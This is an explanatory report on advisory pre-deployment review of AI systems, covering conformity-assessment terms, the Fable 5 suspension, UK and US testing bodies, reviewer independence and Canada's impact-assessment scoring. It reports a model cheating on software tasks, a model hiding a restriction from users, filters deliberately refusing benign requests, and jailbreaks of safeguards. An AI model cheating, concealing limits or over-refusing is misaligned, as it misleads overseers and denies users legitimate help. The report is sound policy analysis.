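# Advisory review of AI systems before deployment: safety, reliability and ethical compliance

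## What a pre-deployment review is and who carries it out

A pre-deployment review is an examination of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it reaches its users. The reviewer looks for evidence on whether the system could cause serious harm, works consistently and complies with stated ethical principles. The review is advisory if it ends in an opinion or recommendation and someone else decides whether to deploy the system. The system may be a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users, or a program that a welfare office has bought to select claims for closer checking. Governments took up this work recently. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. A few months after the launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described the testing of advanced AI as a new science with virtually no established standards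 of best practice. Much of the field's vocabulary is older and comes from the checking of manufactured goods.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability). In the weeks before, AISI, the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, no tester found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Three days after the release, the US government used export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time,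 so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had set this off by finding a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI at the time, CAISSI since autumn 2026) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

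### Checking against a requirement

Nobody had agreed beforehand how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic conceded that developers had no common scale of severity and governments had no common standard for when to act. This makes review harder, because most formal checking starts from a requirement. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standards vocabulary published as ISO/IEC 17000, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Conformity assessment is the demonstration that an object fulfils such requirements.

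In engineering, verification means checking with evidence that a system meets requirements stated beforehand. Validation means checking that those requirements are the right ones for the intended use, since a system can meet a requirement that doesn't matter. Verification was easier for Fable 5's new filter, because testers could try the Amazon technique many times and count the failures. Whether blocking that technique was worth requiring is a question of validation, and the evidence on that is less favorable. If Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could produce the same exploit demonstration, the filter denied attackers very little. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

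ISO/IEC distinguish verification from validation somewhat differently. Under their definitions, both require objective evidence that the object has fulfilled specified requirements, but verification confirms that a claim is true, typically one about results already obtained, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for checks on held-out data during development. When a developer says it has "validated" a model, readers should find out which of these it means.

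A review also needs to define what it is checking. An AI model is the trained program, while an AI system is the model together with its data, interface, safeguards and human users in a given setting. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Findings about one do not carry over to the other. The AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Such a test shows much more about what the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards than about what an ordinary customer could get from it. Good test results for a model can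 also mislead, because they do not cover what a buyer adds to it. A welfare office, for example, adds its own records, its own threshold for flagging a claim and its own caseworkers, who may or may not question a flag.

Several activities can go into a review, and people often use their names interchangeably.

| Activity | Meaning in ISO/IEC 17000 | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure | Scoring a model on a fixed set of microbiology questions |
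| Inspection | Examining an object and judging whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones | Checking a system's technical documentation against a law |
| Audit | Gathering relevant information and judging objectively how far the object fulfils specified requirements | Examining how a developer manages quality |
| Certification | A third party's statement that the object has demonstrably fulfilled specified requirements | A certificate for a complete AI system |

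Conformity assessment is the general term for all four, and for verification and validation. Testing is the only one of the four that can be done without a pass mark. When the AI Safety Institute gave language models 101 microbiology questions, it found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, but this result doesn't establish what score should cause concern. In an audit, the auditors must define the requirements before they start. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, gives assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee.

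How much of this system works for AI is disputed. Kuch and Kirmes, in *AI Certification*, argue that the procedures are largely in place but agreed measures are missing, such as how much bias in a dataset is acceptable or what threshold makes a model "robust". For deep neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to predict, they fall back on indirect assessment. A certifier examines the organisation's management system for AI, and monitoring in use covers some of what nobody can yet test. They call such management certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex models. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vouches for the competence of certifiers, so they have a professional stake in certification. A certificate about how a company runs its processes is also weak evidence of how a particular model will behave.

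### Safety, reliability and ethical compliance

Safety is about whether a system can cause serious harm, reliability is about whether it does its job consistently, and ethical compliance is about whether it follows stated principles such as fairness or transparency. Fable 5's results on the three were quite different.

Fable 5 did well on safety, at least by the end of June. It had no known universal jailbreak, and the US government had tested its safeguards twice. But the safeguards also made it less dependable. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block some requests that are probably benign, with a much wider margin than for any earlier model. When a programmer's request trips the filter, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 was also unreliable at completing whole projects, despite its general competence. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of realistic freelance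 projects, it scored about double the next-best model but completed only 16.1% of projects to a professional standard, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

A separate ethical objection was that Fable 5 did not tell users at launch when it restricted help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. A test for cyber misuse would not have caught the concealment, because the filter was working as intended.

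Early work at the AI Safety Institute (AISI) found the same kind of gap. Its researchers asked a language model for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were described as affluent, but only 13% of the time when they were described as less affluent, when it usually suggested historian. AISI presented this as an example from one model, so it is weak evidence of how common the bias is, but no test of chemical or hacking skills would have revealed it. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds made a related complaint in the House of Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis of models did not prevent Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Dodds also mentioned calls for mandatory vetting. Vetting would have helped only if the vetters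 had been looking for such images and had been able to act on what they found.

Single-purpose systems tend to raise more concerns about ethical compliance than about safety or reliability. For example, a program that ranks welfare claims cannot help anyone build a weapon, and it may return the same ranking every time, but it can still treat one group of claimants unfairly.

### Who is checking whom

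ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's interest in the object being assessed. A first party provides the object or is itself the object. A second party has a user interest in it, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls is therefore doing first-party work, even if the consultant belongs to a separate company. ISO/IEC give regulators as an example of second parties because regulators protect the interests of consumers and the public.

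Some of Fable 5's reviewers are hard to classify under this scheme. Anthropic's internal testers were clearly a first party. The private organisations that tested alongside them may have been a third party or an extension of the first, depending on who controlled their work. Amazon's researchers made the finding that mattered, but they hardly count as disinterested outsiders, because Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. AISI calls itself an independent evaluator, and it is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to a government that uses AI itself, so it is arguable whether it is a second or a third party. In AI policy, "third-party" often means only "someone other than the developer", a much looser definition than ISO/IEC's.

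The distinction has legal weight under the EU's AI Act. Kuch and Kirmes explain that providers of some high-risk systems may declare conformity themselves (first-party assessment), while others must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that the authorities have designated for the task. Kuch and Kirmes reserve "certification" for accredited third parties, whereas ISO/IEC's definition requires only a third party, accredited or not.

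### Advisory and binding review

In its 2024 account of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote that it "is not a regulator" and that it provides "a secondary check". It does not aim to designate any system as "safe", it gives feedback without warranty, and it takes no responsibility for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it evaluates. Its role has not changed much since. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in April 2026 that the institute assesses safeguards and suggests mitigations (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

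Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange on 16 June in which a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before launch. The peer said that some of these could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the model but did not address the alleged weaknesses. The peer's account is compatible with Anthropic's, since the company denied only that testers had found a *universal* jailbreak. If the peer is right, nothing improper happened under the British arrangement, because AISI's role was to advise and the decision to release was Anthropic's.

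The peer thought this was not enough and wanted AISI to have statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called in July for something similar, a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. The minister replied in the Lords that developers give AISI early access because they respect it, and that regulators in each sector are best placed to know the risks there. In early August, Narayan defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). But an advisory body depends on developers' goodwill, and by September there were reports that AISI had missed out on early access to several new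 American models.

In a binding review, the reviewer's conclusion determines whether deployment may go ahead. Where the AI Act requires a notified body, the provider may affix the CE mark, which indicates conformity for products on the European market, only after a positive assessment. The American directive of 12 June was also binding, but it hardly resembled a review because the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic objected to the lack of process, but it wants governments to be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts".

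Some reviews are not clearly advisory or mandatory. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to, and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The federal framework that followed is voluntary and gives the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Its standards were still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Review under this framework is formally advisory, but a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best model for nearly three weeks may not see the request as optional.

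### The kinds of reviewer

Safety institutes such as AISI and CAISI test advanced models, usually without power to forbid their release. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 assessments but still lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Sector regulators, such as Ofcom for communications in the UK, have legal powers but mostly oversee how AI is used within a single industry. Certification bodies compare a product or an organisation with a published standard and issue a certificate. Ethics committees, usually a mix of specialists and lay members, weigh a proposed use against stated principles and tend to rely more on argument than measurement. Private auditors and evaluators work by contract or by invitation. One of them, the nonprofit METR, detected cheating on software tasks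 more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same environment. Several of these bodies may review the same system, but none of them assesses safety, reliability and ethical compliance all well.

### The steps of a review

ISO/IEC name a run of functions that begins with selecting what to examine and determining its characteristics. The assessor then reviews the results, decides whether they demonstrate that the object fulfils the requirements, issues a statement if they do, and repeats the checks later to keep the statement valid. "Decision" here means the assessor's own conclusion. The decision to deploy is a separate act, and in an advisory review it belongs to someone else. An advisory review of an AI system can follow roughly the same order, with extra room for the ethical questions:

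1. Settle the reviewer's mandate, access and independence.
2. Decide which systems to review, and how deeply.
3. Test for dangerous capabilities and try to defeat the safeguards.
4. Measure whether the system does its intended job consistently.
5. Turn ethical and social principles into checks, and test for fairness.
6. Put the case to an ethics committee and to the people whom the system will affect.
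7. Write the opinion, with its evidence, conditions and limits, and settle what follows from it, including when to look again.

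## Giving the reviewer a mandate, access and independence

Before testing starts, someone has to settle what entitles the reviewer to examine the system, how much of it the reviewer may see, and who can appoint, pay, dismiss or silence the reviewer. Skilled testing cannot make up for poor arrangements. A team that sees only a chatbot's public website cannot find out what the model would do without its filters, and if the developer can dismiss the team, it has a reason to soften its criticism.

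### Agreement or legal power

The British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, both rely on voluntary agreements. The British arrangement dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where developers agreed to submit new models for testing before release. Within months there were signs that some had not done so. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called on the next government to name any developer that had refused and to report the developer's reasons. The MPs could threaten little more than embarrassment, because refusing broke no law.

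Voluntary review has advantages. The UK could set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) without first passing a statute. A cooperative developer may also show a reviewer things that no statute would have listed, and its engineers probably talk more freely to a reviewer who cannot fine them. AISI lists privileged access to companies' development approaches among its resources, and this access helps it support those companies' decisions about safety.

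Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that refuses review saves time, while a rival that cooperates accepts delay and possible bad publicity. A law requiring review would place the same demand on both. It would also let the reviewer publish a harsh finding without worrying that the developer will withhold its next model.

Companies that are required to share information can still be candid if the law limits how regulators may use it. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, under a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee also wants to extend "limited-use" protections. Under these protections, regulators could not base penalties on what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity,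 but they could still investigate independently.

Some developers now favour mandatory rules. OpenAI, for example, has called for safety requirements on frontier companies, including independent assessments. TechRadar (2026) points out that this would serve OpenAI's own interests, because a company with billions of dollars can absorb the cost of testing much more easily than a smaller rival. That self-interest is a weak argument against mandatory rules, though it is a good reason to watch how legislators draft them.

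A public body buying a system, such as a welfare office, can also use the purchase contract to require access to test data, error logs and the vendor's engineers. Its bargaining power is greatest just before it signs, but may be limited even then. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, and that these organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify the risks.

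### How much the reviewer may see

| Access | What it lets a reviewer conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That a failure found in testing is one customers could meet too | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Version with reduced safeguards | Roughly what someone could get from the model after beating its safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to beat |
| Weights | How easily someone who holds the model could retrain it to stop refusing | What the developer knew and decided |
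| Internal documents | Whether the developer's public claims match its own records | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Staff | Why the developer made its choices, and what worries the people who built the system | Whatever staff are afraid to say |

One successful jailbreak through the public interface proves that the safeguards can fail, but a hundred failed attempts show only that the team did not find one in the time it had. A version with the safeguards switched off gives better evidence of what the model can do, and AISI used such versions for its cyber tests of OpenAI's models. The reviewer also needs the finished product to test the safeguards. The reviewer must check, or take on trust, that both versions share the same underlying model and that the developer did not keep training it after handing it over.

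A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behavior. Access to them matters most when the developer intends to publish them. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests, so a reviewer needs to try this to test what will circulate. A developer may reasonably offer to do the retraining itself, to the reviewer's specification, but the reviewer then has to trust the developer's account of the result. With a closed model, holding the weights lets a reviewer study the model's internal workings and run tests that the developer cannot watch, but it also makes the reviewer a target for thieves.

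Documents and interviews can settle questions that prompting can't. Fable 5, for example, had a concealed restriction on help with developing language models. Anthropic expected it to affect so little traffic that an outside tester would have found it only by luck, but an engineer could have explained it in a minute. A reviewer may also learn from records that a benchmark's questions leaked into the training data, or that a company ran ten tests and published the best three.

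Interviews are much less useful if staff cannot speak freely. Former employees of AI companies told MPs that commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Reviewers therefore have reason to want legal protection for whistleblowers.

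The Australian committee would go further than any of the existing schemes described here by embedding evaluators in a lab, with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. It suggests that labs training offshore could meet the same requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. Embedded evaluators could watch a model develop over months, whereas most pre-release testers see it only shortly before launch. But they would also share an office with the people they assess, which can make it harder to write a critical report.

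### Who can put pressure on the reviewer

One way to judge a reviewer's independence is to ask who could harm it and how. Developers can't cut AISI's budget, because it receives £66 million a year in public funding. It also has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing resources. However, any developer can still refuse to give it access to a model.

Staff ties to developers are another source of pressure. AISI's senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it is hard to see where else the expertise would come from. Future jobs are probably a bigger problem than past ones, because a tester who hopes to join a developer has a reason to please it. A related case reached Parliament in September 2026. Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research funder ARIA, had taken a senior role at Anthropic and intended to keep both posts. Chi Onwurah,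 who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too significant to manage through recusal. ARIA does not review models for release, but any body that does should have an answer to that question.

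Control over publication is less obvious. AISI publishes a lot of research but gives ministers some of its most important advice in private. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, chose to read MPs parts of a letter that the institute had sent him over the weekend, including its conclusion. In that conclusion, quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, AISI said it believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

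### The American centre and the White House

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In May 2026 it renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and added new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It has had its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, since autumn 2026.

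The new agreements were a reversal for an administration that had earlier scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly. The agreements let officials from across the government test models, including in classified settings, partly to encourage "voluntary product improvements", but left the testing standards unclear. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said the centre would have to publish what it was testing for as well as whom it was testing with. The press release announcing the agreements disappeared from the website of the centre's parent agency. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, but outsiders had little basis for judging what a clean result meant.

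In October the broadcaster CNA carried a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

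This argument has some merit, since a tester whom nobody consults has little influence. But the move would put the centre's leaders under officials who make AI policy and deal with the companies. The leaders would find it awkward to report that a model is dangerous if the White House has already decided that the country needs it. The centre's independence from developers would not protect it from that pressure. As of May, it also had no permanent legal standing, which makes it easier for an administration to rename, move or restaff it.

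### AISI and the missing models

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners. AISI did not get to test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of a pre-release evaluation, and that similar American organisations had access. A week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the US had Mythos 5.1, and that AISI could still test a range of models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

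On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Cairncross, was by then also helping to manage CAISSI. The same official was therefore involved in running the American tester and in deciding when the British one could start.

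Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, unless the Americans had already finished their own reviews. The official's reason for the policy is more persuasive. A model that finds software vulnerabilities might find them in American government systems, and Washington wants to secure those systems before more people have the model. However, the delay could make AISI's tests less useful even if it always got access eventually, because a developer has most freedom to act on a tester's findings before launch, and a long American review could use up all of that time.

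LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the White House dropped the request after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time from the Politico report to the reversal. The interruption lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

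It is unclear how much access was restored. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, whereas the White House had made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not list every model that AISI was testing. He told reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. In July, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* (2026) had already warned that the UK could lose access to critical technologies at the whim of its partners.

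### The Commons committee's proposals

On 18 November, five weeks after Narayan's announcement, another group of MPs recommended giving access a legal basis. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and of independent verification of safety claims. It calls AISI's work invaluable but concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company safety assessments differ. The last problem would remain even if every developer gave reviewers full access, because a company could still launch a system after a reviewer found a serious weakness.

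Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The MPs were not satisfied, because companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The Society for Computers & Law reports that the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could order outside checks of developers' safety claims, halt dangerous training runs or tests, delay or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

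The committee would have ministers decide what risks society should accept, AISI supply the technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the result. Keeping AISI out of enforcement should preserve some of the trust it now depends on, but not all of it, because a developer that shows AISI a weakness may expect the regulator to hear about it. The new powers would probably have to come with something like Australia's limited-use protection.

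A more serious limit is that, as the committee notes, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, and that might well be enough for a mass-market product. That condition would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain. A British statute also could not stop the White House from pressuring an American company. The recommended powers would help most against a developer that wants British customers but would rather avoid testing.

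The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants legislation. In September its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* similarly complained that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of those that pose unacceptable risks. It called for a single AI regulator.

The government had published no formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. The closest it had come was Burnham's appearance before MPs on 30 November, when he said he wanted international agreement that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he hopes to secure the agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and he also offered companies AISI's expertise to help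 evaluate their models. Review under that offer would still be voluntary. The Commons committee had already said that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

### Auditors whom the companies hire

The White House has meanwhile encouraged developers to bring in outside reviewers themselves. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with it that contained four commitments but no deadlines. They agreed on some deadlines when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). Each is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls that monitor the alignment of its models, so that the models do not get into digital or technical systems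 in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines that do exist is also odd, because the companies may hire their auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Those standards will be the companies' own, so even a scrupulous auditor might be able to verify only that a company follows its own rules, without validating the rules themselves.

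The company picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, which creates a familiar conflict of interest. An auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to overlook problems, and a company that dislikes strict auditors can look for a lenient one. If the company also controls what the auditor examines and publishes, the audit is close to a first-party assessment.

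Possible remedies differ in how much control they take from the company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI, and that the UK's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. This would keep out incompetent auditors, but AISI would need a wider mandate, and the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. A company could also let its independent board committee hire and dismiss the auditor, as American law requires for the financial auditors of listed companies. Managers would then no longer choose who reviews their work, but the board would still answer to the same shareholders.

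The Commons committee's regulator would change more, because developers could no longer decide whether verification happens. To remove the conflict entirely, the regulator would also have to assign the auditor, collect the fee from the developer and receive the report directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also went beyond the accord in November, when he published proposed principles for AI legislation that include testing, auditing and independent evaluators. The accord, which Anthropic signed, lets the company choose its own auditor by New Year's Eve.

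## Deciding which systems to review and how deeply

Even a reviewer with a secure mandate and full access has to leave most systems unexamined. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* reports over 300 AI projects across 80% of Canadian federal institutions in 2019-20, before generative AI became common. If a modest review took three people four weeks, 300 reviews would take about 80 person-years, a large part of a year's work for AISI's entire technical staff.

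The rule for choosing which systems to review must be easy to apply, because it has to be applied to every system, including those that won't be reviewed. Existing schemes are mostly based on the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, or the system's purpose.

### Computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra duties. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the earlier US federal threshold was ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also uses 10²⁶.

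Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, so it knows early whether to expect a review. Large runs also need expensive hardware, which is hard to hide.

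Developers can use the same calculation to keep a model below the threshold. The model above would cross it with 17 trillion training tokens but not with 15 trillion, though the two versions would probably be about equally capable. The threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over three years. De Mooy points out that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run can also change a model's capabilities with very little extra compute.

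De Mooy concludes that compute is useful for screening systems but doesn't define their risk, which seems right. Compute works well enough for deciding which developers must talk to a reviewer, because an unnecessary conversation is a small burden, but low compute is a poor reason to exempt a developer from that conversation.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger is based on the abilities that worry people, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It catches small, efficient models that a compute threshold would miss, and it can account for training done after the main run.

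A capability trigger is hard to apply because somebody has to test the model to find out whether it needs further testing. If the developer runs the first test, it can make a half-hearted effort and report a low score. The developer also can't know before training whether the model will qualify for review. De Mooy wants governments to publish the categories of capability that lead to review but keep the tests classified, much as export-control rules long included published key lengths for encryption. The current US framework has a capability trigger, but it is unpublished.

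Capability thresholds become outdated quickly too. Language models improved so fast on AISI's microbiology questions that a threshold of 50% would have covered no models at first and ordinary products two years later. A threshold set at the exploit demonstration that got Fable 5 suspended would also have covered several weaker models that nobody proposed to withdraw.

### Intended use

A program that ranks welfare claims can help decide who gets money for rent, but it may run on an ordinary office computer and have no dangerous abilities. Triggers based on computing power or dangerous abilities would then not select it for review. A trigger based on intended use would, and an official with no technical training can apply it by reading a description of what the program will be used for.

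The description used to decide how deeply to review a system usually comes from the company selling it or the office buying it. A vendor can say that a tool "supports caseworkers" when in practice it decides claims. Uses also change over time. A department may buy a program to sort its post and later let it decide which claims to pay first, without anyone treating this as a new system. General-purpose models are even harder to describe, because their developers can't list everything customers will do with them.

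### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government scores automated decision systems on their intended use. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting a system into production. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only support an official's decision, so a vendor's claim that a human makes the final decision does not exempt a system.

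The assessment is a questionnaire which, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation as of May 2026. Many are factual, such as those in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) on whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it will keep learning in use, and who collected the training data. Others require judgement, such as how much the system will affect people's rights, dignity, health or income, rated on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The mitigation questions cover whom the department has consulted, how it checks its data, whether it keeps an audit trail, how clients can appeal and how it protects their privacy.

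The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers add up to at most 77. If the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score, and otherwise it deducts nothing. It then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage, which places the system in one of four levels.

The score bands below are current, but the duties come from the directive's 2023 text. According to the Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government*, an amendment of 24 June 2025 strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring. A department planning a system therefore has to check its duties against the amended version. Peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

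| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
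| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The requirements for explaining decisions also get stricter at higher levels. At Level I the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, while at Levels III and IV it has to explain the decision to each person who is refused a benefit.

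The peer reviewer may be a government expert, an academic, a researcher at a non-governmental organisation or a contractor with relevant expertise. The department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets the department that commissions the review choose the reviewers, which creates the same conflict of interest as when AI companies hire their own auditors. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The review is advisory in the strict sense because the department doesn't have to accept the findings.

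### Scoring a benefits system

Suppose a federal department buys a program that ranks housing-benefit claims by how likely they are to contain errors. An officer checks the claims at the top of the list and decides whether to pay them. The Secretariat's scoring tables list the maximum score for each area but not the points for each answer, so the scores here are assumptions.

| Area | Questions | Maximum | Assumed score | Main reasons |
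|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 | Serves disadvantaged groups and could attract fraud |
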